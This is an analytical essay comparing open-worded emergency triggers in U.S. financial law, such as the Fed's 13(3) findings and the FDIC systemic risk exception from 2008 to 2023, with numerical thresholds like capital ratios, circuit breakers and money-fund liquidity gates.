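On Tuesday 16 September, the day after the bankruptcy, the same five governors authorised a loan of up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed large amounts of mortgage-related debt. The minutes describe a "rapid and extreme liquidity shortage" and an imminent bankruptcy that was "likely to have a systemic effect" on fragile markets. In its press release at nine that evening, the Federal Reserve (2008) was more cautious, stating only that a disorderly failure "could" add to the fragility. The loan was for two years, and the government was to take 79.9 per cent of the company. AIG's shareholders later sued over those terms.

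Officials say they treated AIG and Lehman differently because of the security each could offer. AIG could pledge everything it owned, including insurance businesses that were still sound, whereas officials did not believe that Lehman had enough to pledge. The distinction is defensible. The minutes show that the Board compared AIG with "situations recently confronted", but they do not record what it concluded. The Board also underestimated how much AIG would need. By 1 October AIG had drawn about $62 billion, and on 6 October the Board authorised up to $37.8 billion more.

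The Fed's treatment of London subsidiaries is harder to explain. Lehman had asked for its London dealer to be allowed to borrow from the dealers' facility, and the Fed refused. A week later, on 21 September, the Board authorised loans to the London dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. The statutory trigger had not changed, but markets had worsened, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under Fed supervision. Officials may therefore have had good reasons for changing course, but the trigger did not require them to record any.

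By this stage the finding had become a formula. Between 16 September and 23 November 2008 the Board authorised lending at least nine times with the words "Given the unusual and exigent circumstances", which opened a sentence about something else. On 3 October it used them to approve a scheme for lending directly to money market funds. The emergency had not eased a week later, but the Board cancelled the scheme after consulting people in the market, because some of those it concerned disliked it.

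### Wachovia, Citigroup and the guarantee for every bank

Officials first used the systemic risk exception for Wachovia, on the last weekend of September 2008, seventeen years after Congress wrote it. Wachovia was the country's fourth-largest banking organisation, with assets of about $812 billion. It had lost more than $9 billion in half a year, and the FDIC expected it to run out of cash soon.

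The ordinary rules would have cost the insurance fund nothing, according to projections described in the GAO's April 2010 review. Bondholders and foreign depositors would have borne the losses. The agencies feared that similar investors would then pull their money out of other American banks. They had a recent example in Washington Mutual, which regulators had closed under the ordinary rules on 25 September, with heavy losses for its bondholders. This reasoning fits the statute well, because it concerns the harm from obeying the cost limits.

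Under the deal announced on Monday 29 September, Citigroup would buy Wachovia's banking business and bear the first $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool of loans, and the FDIC would bear the rest. Within days, Wells Fargo offered to buy all of Wachovia without FDIC money. That offer casts doubt on the finding, although both banks had asked for FDIC help when they bid on the Sunday. Treasury and FDIC officials told the GAO that one measure of success was that Wachovia had been able to open on the Monday. A condition that no private buyer was available, like the one Congress later put into Title II, would have been met on the Sunday but no longer met by the end of the week.

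#### Guaranteeing bank debt

Two weeks later officials stretched the exception much further. On 14 October the Secretary signed a finding that let the FDIC guarantee new debt issued by banks and their parent companies, along with certain uninsured deposits. One strong piece of evidence was the gap between the rate banks charged each other and the rate on Treasury bills, a common gauge of distrust among banks. It passed four percentage points that month, up from about 1.4 at the start of the year. The FDIC was also worried about withdrawals of uninsured deposits, but its evidence was weak because it was not tracking them and relied on anecdotes from banks and their supervisors. Treasury also argued that money might move to other countries that were introducing guarantees.

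The finding raised a legal difficulty because the statute refers to complying with the cost limits "with respect to an insured depository institution", while the agencies had made what they called a generic finding about all of them. They argued that "an institution" can mean one or more institutions, since in federal law the singular normally includes the plural. The GAO thought there was some support for this. Congress had been thinking of single large failures in 1991, but nothing it wrote clearly excluded a danger to the whole industry.

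The GAO had sharper doubts about who could receive the help. Other parts of the same section barred FDIC assistance to open banks that were not in trouble, and another provision barred use of the fund to benefit bank affiliates. Once a finding was made, however, the FDIC could "take other action or provide assistance under this section". The agencies read "other action" as a separate power, free of the section's restrictions. The GAO raised four objections:

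- Congress used "action" and "assistance" interchangeably elsewhere in the section.
- The exception expressly lifted two restrictions, which suggests that it left the others in place.
- On the agencies' reading the restrictions meant nothing, because any help that broke the rules for "assistance" became lawful as "other action".
- The 1991 law aimed to make bank rescues harder, so Congress was unlikely to have hidden a vast new power inside an exception.

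The agencies replied that Congress had amended the exception in 2009, knowing about the guarantees, and had not prohibited them. They also relied on the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The GAO gave both replies some weight. It also noted that the FDIC had treated the restriction on healthy banks as binding in its 1992 policy and again for Citigroup in January 2009. The FDIC's published rules for the guarantee programme did not explain the new interpretation. The GAO did not call the programme unlawful but recommended that Congress clarify the text.

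The programme went fairly well. Banks and their parents issued more than $600 billion of guaranteed debt, and by the end of 2009 the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges against $6.6 billion in claims. These results are a good argument for having the power, but they are irrelevant to whether Congress had granted it.

#### Announcing first and finding later

Citigroup's share price fell from over $14 to below $4 during November 2008. On Sunday 23 November the agencies announced that the government would invest $20 billion and share losses on a pool of assets worth up to $306 billion. Fed staff estimated that if Citigroup failed, the bank most exposed to it would lose about 2.6 per cent of its core capital, a loss any large bank could survive. The case for intervening therefore depended on confidence and on Citigroup's place in the payment system. Citigroup had more than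 $500 billion in foreign deposits, compared with about $30 billion at Wachovia, and the agencies expected foreign depositors to judge all American banks by what happened to their money.

The Secretary did not sign the finding until 15 January 2009. By then investors had relied on the government's promise for nearly two months, so deciding that the trigger was not met would have caused the panic the promise was meant to prevent.

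In two other cases the Secretary never made a finding. On 16 January 2009 the FDIC announced an agreement in principle to share losses on assets of Bank of America, and in March it announced a scheme to support purchases of bad loans. Both boards had recommended using the exception, but the Secretary had signed nothing by the time of the GAO's review. Bank of America eventually paid $425 million to cancel a guarantee it had never formally received, on the ground that the announcement alone had been valuable. Counts of the exception's use differ because officials announced five rescues in 2008 and 2009, but the Secretary made three findings.

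The GAO called such announcements "de facto determinations". They calm markets and encourage risk-taking much as a finding does, but the duties to consult the President, keep records and notify Congress apply only after a finding. Drafters who attach safeguards to a finding should expect officials to make an announcement before they make the finding.

### Ending an emergency: 2020

Nobody seriously disputed that the trigger was met in March 2020. The coronavirus had shut much of the economy, and investors were selling even Treasury bonds to raise cash. Between 17 March and 9 April the Board announced Section 13(3) programmes for short-term company debt, securities dealers, money market funds, corporate bonds, asset-backed securities, medium-sized businesses, states and cities, and banks lending to small firms. In late March Congress passed the CARES Act, which provided at least $454 billion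 to absorb losses.

These programmes met the broad-eligibility requirement that Congress had added in 2010, though lending to cities and buying corporate bonds were far from the Fed's usual business. Much of their effect again came from the announcements. The municipal programme could lend up to $500 billion but had only two borrowers, the state of Illinois and New York's transport authority.

On 19 November 2020 the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, wrote to the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, that the programmes backed by CARES Act money would end on 31 December. He asked the Fed to return the unused money and to extend four other programmes for 90 days. The Fed took the unusual step of disagreeing in public, at a time when new infections were running at more than 150,000 a day. It said it would prefer to keep all the programmes for a "still-strained and vulnerable economy". Powell agreed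 the next day to return the money.

Mnuchin argued that Congress had meant the lending to stop at the end of the year, and that the programmes had achieved their purpose because markets had recovered. His critics replied that markets had recovered partly because the programmes existed, and that winter might bring new trouble. Both positions were reasonable, and the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances" could not settle the disagreement. To extend four programmes, the Board had to find that the emergency continued, while the others closed on the same date under the same economic conditions. Closing them required no finding, because the Fed could not renew a programme without the Secretary's approval and Mnuchin only had to withhold it.

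Congress settled the matter in late December by taking back about $429 billion and barring officials from restarting most of the programmes concerned. Ending the lending had taken a date, a veto and this statute, although an open-worded trigger had been enough to start it.

The problem had shown up earlier, in 2009, when the FDIC extended its guarantees of bank debt and deposits and decided, after consulting other regulators, that it did not need a new finding. Its officials told the GAO that conditions had improved but had not returned to what they were before the crisis. That test is much easier to meet than "serious adverse effects", and an economy can continue to meet it for years after a crisis.

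### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's later review of its own supervision, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday 9 March 2023, and the bank's managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Together, those sums are about four-fifths of the bank's deposits. Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets and $89 billion in deposits, lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours that Friday. When the banks failed, about 88 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and 67 per cent of Signature's were uninsured.

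The recommendations from the FDIC and the Fed gave six grounds, which the GAO set out in its 2025 review. The staff argued that under the ordinary rules, uninsured depositors at other banks would withdraw their money, draining those banks of cash and making them lend less. They also argued that businesses would be unable to pay their employees, investors would lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy would suffer. Both boards agreed unanimously.

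Officials had better evidence in 2023 than in October 2008. Over the weekend, supervisors collected current figures from banks on withdrawals, cash and borrowing, and the Treasury learned that runs were under way elsewhere. But its staff also worked from balance sheets dated 31 December, and they heard from the venture capital industry, whose companies had their money in Silicon Valley Bank. Some of the people describing the danger therefore stood to gain from the rescue, though neither their interest nor the older data makes the conclusion wrong.

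The staff's argument about confidence also went beyond the exception, which covers harm caused by obeying the cost limits. It included harm from the "sudden failures" themselves, which no rescue of depositors could undo. The Treasury staff's argument stayed within the exception. Obeying the limits was highly likely to mean losses for uninsured depositors, and those losses could lead uninsured depositors at other banks to run. Nobody put a figure on the damage.

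#### Below the $250 billion line

In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed could decide which of those rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were both below $250 billion, but in 2023 officials found that letting depositors at either bank take losses would seriously damage the economy or the financial system.

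The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The 2018 line concerned how closely to supervise a bank, while the finding concerned how other depositors would react if that bank's depositors lost money. Neither bank had to be large for that reaction to matter. Still, the line drew attention to the wrong quantity. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits had equalled 70 to 80 per cent of its total assets every year since 2018, while the median for similar banks was 31 to 41 per cent. Both banks had also grown several times faster than their peers. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), a preliminary review published seven weeks after the failures, blamed risky business strategies and weak management of cash and risk. It also said that supervisors had noticed the problems but not done enough about them. Much of the emergency was therefore visible beforehand to people who already had the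 power to act, and no wording of the exception would have made them act sooner.

First Republic, the third regional bank to collapse in the first half of 2023, was a larger failure than Silicon Valley Bank, according to Carpenter and Contino (2023) in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures of 2023*. When it failed at the start of May, JPMorgan bought it and took on all its deposits, so the FDIC did not need the exception. Depositors were safe in both cases, but the legal route depended on whether a buyer had turned up in time.

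On the same Sunday in March, the Fed also used Section 13(3) to offer banks loans of up to a year. It counted their bonds at face value, although many were worth considerably less after interest rates had risen. The loans were not reckless, because the borrowing bank still owed the whole debt and the Treasury pledged $25 billion against losses. But the Fed accepted collateral worth less than the loan, under much the same clause that had supposedly made it impossible to lend to Lehman.

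That programme outlasted the panic. Its interest rate was supposed to deter borrowers, but late in 2023 it fell below what the Fed was paying on banks' deposits, so banks could borrow from the Fed and leave the money there at a profit. Borrowing rose above $160 billion before the Fed raised the rate in January 2024, and new lending stopped in March when the year was up.

### What flexibility gained and what it cost

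The best argument for the open words is the variety of the cases. Officials faced a run on repos, an insurer unable to meet demands for collateral, a market for bank debt that had stopped working, a pandemic, and depositors who could empty a bank using their phones. A list of the emergencies legislators knew about in 1932 or 1991 would have left out most of these. Officials also acted within days, sometimes within hours. They never failed to declare an emergency in these crises because "unusual and exigent" or "serious adverse effects" was too narrow. Lehman is the strongest candidate for a missed emergency, and the dispute there is about collateral.

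The cost shows up first in the written reasons. The Board's minutes list the papers that members had in front of them for each decision in 2008:

| Decision | Date of vote | Background papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns loan of up to $30 billion | Sunday 16 March | None |
| AIG loan of up to $85 billion | Tuesday 16 September | Draft resolution and loan agreement |
| Wachovia | Sunday 28 September | Staff memorandum and summary of the bank's debts |
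| Guarantee of bank debt | Monday 13 October | Staff memorandum and legal analysis |
| Citigroup | Sunday 23 November | None; the final memorandum followed on 3 December |

Officials knew more than the list shows, because they were sharing data by telephone and email throughout. The GAO accepted that they need some flexibility in a crisis. Yet the two decisions with no papers committed the government to some of its largest risks, and a memorandum finished ten days after the vote cannot have informed that vote. The FDIC's signed memorandum of March 2023 shows that a weekend is long enough to write down the reasons for a decision before making it.

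Another drawback of a rescue is that creditors come to expect the next one. But imposing losses can supply the evidence for a rescue, as the losses at Washington Mutual did for Wachovia three days later. The FDIC has acknowledged the tension between containing a panic and making investors bear their losses. In 2024 regulators told certain large banks that their plans for an orderly failure must not assume use of the exception. That instruction is sensible, but depositors who remember 2023 may still expect regulators to use the exception.

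Another problem is uneven treatment. Defenders of the decisions explain the different treatment of Lehman and AIG by differences in collateral, and that of Washington Mutual and Wachovia by how much worse the markets had become. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders cannot easily test them, because open wording lets officials treat any difference between two firms as decisive. Four days after the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, a senator from Oklahoma asked the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, whether depositors at small banks in his state would get the same protection. She answered that they would only if she and the two boards found that leaving them unprotected would create systemic risk. She described the statute accurately, but her answer gave large depositors at small banks a reason to move their money to big ones.

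## Using a number instead: how financial thresholds have performed

If the systemic risk exception had depended on a numerical threshold, Yellen could have told the senator from Oklahoma exactly which banks it covered. But depositors could have worked that out too, and those at banks that narrowly missed the threshold would have had good reason to withdraw their money.

Numerical thresholds are more common in decisions narrower than declaring an emergency. Regulators and exchanges use them to decide when to close a weak bank, when to stop trading in shares and when a fund may refuse withdrawals. Banks write them into bonds meant to absorb losses. All four kinds have now been through a crisis, and in each case the drafters chose the number with an earlier crisis in mind.

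### A capital ratio for closing banks

A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with assets of $100 billion and debts of $98 billion has capital of $2 billion, and becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 2 per cent of their value. Under a regime called prompt corrective action, American regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must take harsher measures as a bank falls into lower categories.

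Congress created the regime in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis. In the 1980s regulators had let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many lost more money. Politicians sometimes encouraged the delay. In 1987 five senators met regulators on behalf of Lincoln Savings, which the government took over two years later. A fixed ratio was supposed to make regulators act even if they or a politician thought a bank deserved more time.

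The lowest capital threshold for banks is the firmest. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) classes a bank as "critically undercapitalized" when its tangible equity (roughly, capital without intangible assets such as goodwill) is 2 per cent or less of its total assets. The regulator then has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator or, if the FDIC agrees, to take another course and document why it would work better. The U.S. Code sets a 90-day deadline for credit unions too. Even this regime contains some open wording. The U.S. Code puts a bank in the next category up if its capital is "significantly below the required minimum level", and regulators had to supply the figure.

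None of these thresholds helped in March 2023. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a core capital ratio of 12 per cent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. Signature's was 10 per cent, and the FDIC's inspector general found that it too had been well capitalised before it failed. The two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

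The ratio was late because it came from the accounts. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. The ratio also measured the wrong thing, because capital shows whether a bank can bear losses but not whether it can repay nearly a quarter of its deposits in one day, as Silicon Valley Bank had to. Ninety days is a sensible deadline for a bank whose loans are slowly going bad, but it is too long for one that will run out of cash within days.

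GAO has made the first of these criticisms since the 1990s. In 2011 it recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. In 2024 GAO repeated the idea directly to Congress, suggesting indicators such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. GAO reported that Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

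GAO based its 2024 recommendation on the two banks' supervisory records from January 2018 to March 2023, the agencies' procedures, and interviews with agency staff. It confirmed from the records that examiners had noticed the problems early. It could not tell how many sound banks would have set off the same triggers, because it looked closely only at two banks that had collapsed. FDIC officials told GAO that the new triggers would be cheap to adopt and might help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023. They also said that the indicators that mattered in past crises might not matter in future ones, which is the problem Waismann described.

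### Trading halts in the United States

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop all trading when a share index falls a set amount below the previous day's close. American exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, covers the history of these thresholds.

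| Rules approved | Index | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow Jones | 250 and 400 points, then 12% and 19% | No halts, but the steps shrank as share prices rose |
| January 1997 | Dow Jones | 350 and 550 points, then 5.4% and 8.5% | The index hit both on 27 October 1997, after falls of 4.5% and about 7% |
| April 1998 | Dow Jones | 10%, 20% and 30% | No halt in the crash of 6 May 2010, when the index fell about 9% |
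| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Four halts in March 2020, all at 7% |

The early steps worked less well over time because the exchanges had set them in points, which became a smaller percentage of the Dow as it rose. By January 1997 a fall of 250 points was less than 4 per cent of the index. The exchanges raised the first step to 350 points, which was 5.4 per cent of the index at the time but only 4.5 per cent nine months later. When the Dow fell that far on 27 October, trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points, which triggered the second step and closed the market for the day.

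SEC staff later found that the index had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers were disappearing. The two thresholds were also close together, and reaching the second ended trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry.

The exchanges switched to percentages and set them much higher. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes, without a halt. Even a drop of 10 per cent, the first step, would not have halted trading, because the rules allowed no first-step halt after 2.30 in the afternoon and the plunge began at about 2.32. The exchanges later lowered the steps to their present levels, roughly midway between the two earlier sets.

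In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and each time the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. On the 16th the fall came one second after the market opened, too soon for any committee to have met. The Chicago futures exchange halted its contracts by hand after its staff heard about the stock halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders bought and sold roughly 4,400 contracts.

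The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price swings settled to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. This is good evidence that the halt procedure worked, but much weaker evidence that the halts helped, because nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those four days without them, and on three of the four the index closed below the 7 per cent threshold. The group's conclusion also calls for some caution because it was judging its members' own rule.

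### China's four days

China introduced circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. Its main share index, the CSI 300, had fallen by 45 per cent between June and August 2015, and regulators wanted to prevent another crash. A 5 per cent move would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would stop it for the rest of the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5 per cent at 1.12 in the afternoon. Trading resumed after the halt, and by 1.33 the index had fallen 7 per cent and the market had closed. On Thursday the index was down 5 per cent at 9.42 in the morning, and DW reported that it reached 7 per cent one minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day.

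The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the circuit breaker had amplified the market's swings instead of having the expected effect, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Shanghai shares had lost 12 per cent that week.

The Chinese thresholds repeated the American design of 1997 in the most important ways. They were close to the size of ordinary falls in a volatile market and only two percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market for the day.

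### The rush to sell before a halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains why some investors sell as a trading halt approaches. Anyone who still holds shares when the halt begins cannot sell until trading restarts, whatever news arrives in the meantime. Others will buy the early sellers' shares only at a lower price, which moves the index closer to the threshold. A halt then becomes more likely, and the remaining holders have more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect.

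Economists solved a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, prices were generally lower with the circuit breaker, and they swung much more as they approached the threshold for halting trading. The circuit breaker could raise or lower investors' overall welfare, depending on the circumstances.

The researchers then tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading grew heavier. These results fit the model but do not prove it, because large falls make traders nervous even where no halt is possible, and the United States had no comparable market without circuit breakers in those years. The sample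 also contains only four halts, all within ten days.

China offers a better comparison, because the rule lasted only four trading days. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared second-by-second data on Chinese index futures from those days with data from a period without the rule, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the halt threshold while the rule was in force, but not in the period without it. Demand to trade rose with no increase in the supply of offers. Ordinary volatility, measured separately from the jumps, hardly changed, so the Chinese evidence supports a narrower effect than the American model predicts. Four days is also a very small sample. The economists say there was no major economic news that week, but the yuan was falling, which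 may have frightened investors on its own.

The exchanges' evidence points against a strong magnet effect. The working group noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7 per cent threshold, and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the 13 per cent threshold. A strong magnet effect should have pulled the index past at least one of them. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also found that traders held back before the American halts instead of rushing to sell.

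The two sets of results may be compatible. A 15-minute pause is a small inconvenience. After the first threshold, the American market could also move another six percentage points before reaching the next, while the Chinese market could move only two before it closed. The rush to trade before a halt is probably stronger when traders stand to lose more by being caught in one. But Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, still call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied", which seems right.

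Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, recommends wider thresholds in markets that normally swing more. He also doubts that regulators should rely on the price level alone. He saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as the index approached the threshold in March 2020, and he thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts. Prices are supposed to respond to news, so a fall may only mean that investors have received bad news.

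### The 30 per cent line in money market funds

Money market funds take cash from companies and households, lend it for short periods and let investors withdraw it on demand. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies. After a run on prime funds in 2008, the SEC required them to keep at least 30 per cent of their assets in holdings that could be turned into cash within a week.

In 2014 the SEC adopted a second rule that used the same 30 per cent threshold. From October 2016, a prime fund whose liquid assets fell below that level could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 per cent. It could also stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, a measure the industry calls a gate. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said these powers would reduce the risk of runs. Kara Stein, one of two commissioners who voted against the rule, warned that investors would have "a strong incentive to rush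 to redeem ahead of others" as a gate became more likely.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds for institutions, about 30 per cent of the funds' assets. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) compared daily withdrawals across these funds and found that investors withdrew money faster from those with fewer liquid assets. Withdrawals accelerated as a fund's liquid assets neared 30 per cent of its total. When a fund's liquid assets were one standard deviation lower, an extra one percentage point of its money left each day, about a third of the average daily outflow.

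Investors might simply have been fleeing funds that were short of cash, line or no line. The economists, who all worked at the Federal Reserve Board, checked this in several ways:

- Funds also report the assets they can turn into cash within a day. Anyone worried about cash should have watched that figure even more closely, but it did not predict withdrawals. No fee or gate depended on it.
- In the run of 2008, before fees and gates existed, withdrawals did not accelerate near 30 per cent.
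- Some of each fund's holdings were due to mature on particular days, on dates fixed before the crisis. Changes in liquid assets that came only from those dates still affected withdrawals.
- The result survived controls for the riskiness of each fund's loans and for other features of the fund.

The comparison with 2008 is the least convincing of these checks, because funds then had no 30 per cent requirement and investors had no such figure to follow. The one-day figure is harder to dismiss. Together, the checks make this the best evidence that a threshold can worsen the emergency it was meant for. The asset manager BlackRock told clients that the liquidity figure had become an "amber flashing light" for investors.

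The study cannot show how much smaller the run would have been without the threshold. It also cannot show what happens when funds cross the threshold, because only one did. That fund, run by Northern Trust, imposed neither a fee nor a gate, kept losing money and decided in July to close.

Fund managers worsened the markets they sold into by trying to stay above the 30 per cent threshold. Their liquid assets were supposed to be a reserve for a week like this one, but using them would have brought the ratio closer to the threshold. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) reports the SEC's view that the rule probably encouraged managers to protect their ratios by selling less-liquid assets at poor prices instead. No fund ever charged the fee or imposed the gate.

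The Federal Reserve used its open-worded power under Section 13(3) to stop the run. On 18 March it announced a programme that would lend banks money to buy assets from the funds, and the programme opened five days later. Over the next two weeks daily flows at the institutional funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points. Similar dollar funds based abroad, which could not use the programme, recovered more slowly.

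The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) abolished temporary gates and removed the link between the liquidity figure and the fees. A fund can still stop withdrawals permanently if it is closing down in an orderly way, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The SEC still uses a numerical trigger for fees. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5 per cent of the fund's assets, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Investors cannot easily watch that figure approach the threshold over several days, because it resets to zero each morning. The new threshold has not yet been tested in a crisis like that of March 2020.

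### Bonds that absorb losses at a fixed ratio

After 2008 many banks, mostly outside the United States, issued bonds designed to reduce the need for rescues. If a bank's capital fell to a level set in the contract, usually 5.125 or 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the bonds would turn into shares or lose their value. This would reduce the bank's debt without requiring a decision by any official.

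Credit Suisse had about 16 billion Swiss francs of these bonds when it collapsed in March 2023. Its capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 14.1 per cent, around twice the higher of those triggers. Yet customer deposits had fallen by about 138 billion francs in the last three months of that year, and customers were still withdrawing money in March. The Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS on Sunday 19 March, when the ratio was still far above the triggers.

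The bondholders still lost their money. Their contracts also had an open-worded trigger, which covered a threat to the bank's survival and certain kinds of public support. The Swiss regulator relied on that trigger and on an emergency decree, but a Swiss court later held its decision unlawful.

Much the same had happened in Spain in 2017. Banco Popular reported a capital ratio of about 10 per cent shortly before it ran out of cash, and European authorities wiped out its bonds when they sold it to Santander for one euro. Both banks failed because of withdrawals, but the threshold measured losses.

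The capital ratio did not identify either of these two failures as an emergency, but that does not prove that the ratios are useless. A bank that is losing money slowly may raise new capital because its bonds are getting close to their trigger, and that success would attract little notice.

### When a number works

Some of the faults arise because the figure is already old when people see it, and others because some people can act before it reaches the threshold.

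| Threshold | Age of the figure | What happens at the line | Who can act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% tangible equity | Up to three months | The regulator has 90 days to act | The bank and its depositors |
| 7% fall in the share index | One second | Trading stops automatically for 15 minutes | Traders |
| 30% liquid assets (until 2023) | About a day | The fund's board may impose a fee or gate | Investors and fund managers |
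| 5.125% or 7% capital in bank bonds | Up to three months | The bonds convert or lose their value | The bank, its depositors and bondholders |

Regulators could make the capital ratio more timely by publishing it every day, but depositors could then watch it approach the threshold and withdraw their money early, as investors in money funds did. The share index is always up to date, and its 7 per cent threshold causes less trouble partly because the measure it triggers is so mild. A drafter who ties a severe measure to a public number should expect people to act before the number reaches the threshold.

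It also matters who controls the figure. No single trader can do much to move the S&P 500, but a fund manager can choose which assets to sell, and large banks calculate some of their own risk weights. If a threshold relies on a figure that the regulated firm produces, someone has to check it, and in a fast crisis there may not be time.

Outdated thresholds are easier to fix. Measuring market falls in percentages instead of points mostly solved the problem for circuit breakers, although the first percentages proved too high and the exchanges lowered them in 2012. Other thresholds, including those for computing power in AI laws, have no natural scale like this, so somebody has to keep revising them.

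#### What happens without one

The best argument for numerical triggers is how officials behaved without them. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, examiners were to consider how many serious problems a bank had before taking formal action, but the rules set no threshold. Most of the people GAO interviewed thought the rules were clear and easy to apply. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open problems as the average bank in its supervisory group. Examiners began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

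Fed officials defended the open wording by saying that examiners need discretion to deal with new risks. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has suggested that fixed rules can set a minimum while discretion covers what the rules miss. The Fed accepted GAO's recommendation to add measurable criteria, but GAO later reported that the Fed had not yet done so.

Regulators have rarely used section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, although it covers things that capital ratios miss, such as management and rapid growth. In 1994 Congress gave regulators wide discretion over when to use it. Fed officials told GAO that they had not used it to escalate a concern, and the FDIC had done so three times since January 2018.

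People can also prepare for a numerical trigger. The exchanges rehearse their halts four times a year, and in March 2020 shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, perhaps because traders had some practice by then. It would be hard to rehearse the response to a trigger worded as "serious adverse effects" in the same way.

Thresholds protect only partly against political pressure. A senator cannot argue with a regulator about whether 1.9 per cent is below 2 per cent, but firms can ask Congress to change the threshold in advance. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive did this in 2015, three years before Congress raised the threshold for stricter supervision to $250 billion in assets. Such lobbying is still better than a private meeting about one failing bank, because it takes place in public and usually in calm times.

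Since August 2023 the FDIC has used a numerical trigger that avoids several of these faults. If a bank has not fixed a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement action and explain in writing if they decide against it. The trigger is how long a known problem has lasted, so nobody has to predict what kind of problem will bring down the next bank. Signature's examiners first criticised its planning for a cash shortage in 2018, and under this rule they would have had to consider enforcement action as early as 2019. GAO could not say whether they would have taken it, because the rule only requires them to consider it. The FDIC actually took enforcement action the day before the bank failed.

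## Choosing between open words, numbers and a mixture

The choice between open words and a number depends partly on how often officials will use the power. Kaplow (1992) observes in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually takes lawmakers more effort to write than a standard, because they have to settle its content before anyone acts. With a standard, everyone who later obeys or applies the law has to work out what it means.

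A numerical threshold takes lawmakers longer to draft but saves officials time whenever they apply it. If finding a good threshold took 500 more working days than writing "serious adverse effects", and each use saved five days of argument, the threshold would make up for the extra drafting time after 100 uses. American exchanges compare the share index with their thresholds throughout every trading day, and regulators regularly compare every bank's capital with the 2 per cent line, but officials have used the open-worded systemic risk exception only six times in more than thirty years. On this reasoning, financial law uses numerical triggers in roughly the right places.

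The choice also depends on how much emergencies vary. Kaplow separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content is, so a drafter who finds one number too crude can write several, for different kinds of emergency. This works if the same kinds recur, but the financial emergencies since 2008 have differed too much for that. Emergencies are also rare, and a power that officials use once a decade gives drafters very little data for choosing a number.

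Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out what it requires. Bank regulators ran into this problem in 2026 when they used the phrase "material financial risk" in a proposal on CAMELS ratings, the grades that examiners give banks. Campbell (2026) reports in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks and credit unions complained that the phrase had no clear legal meaning. Supervisors made the same complaint, even though the vague wording could have given them more discretion.

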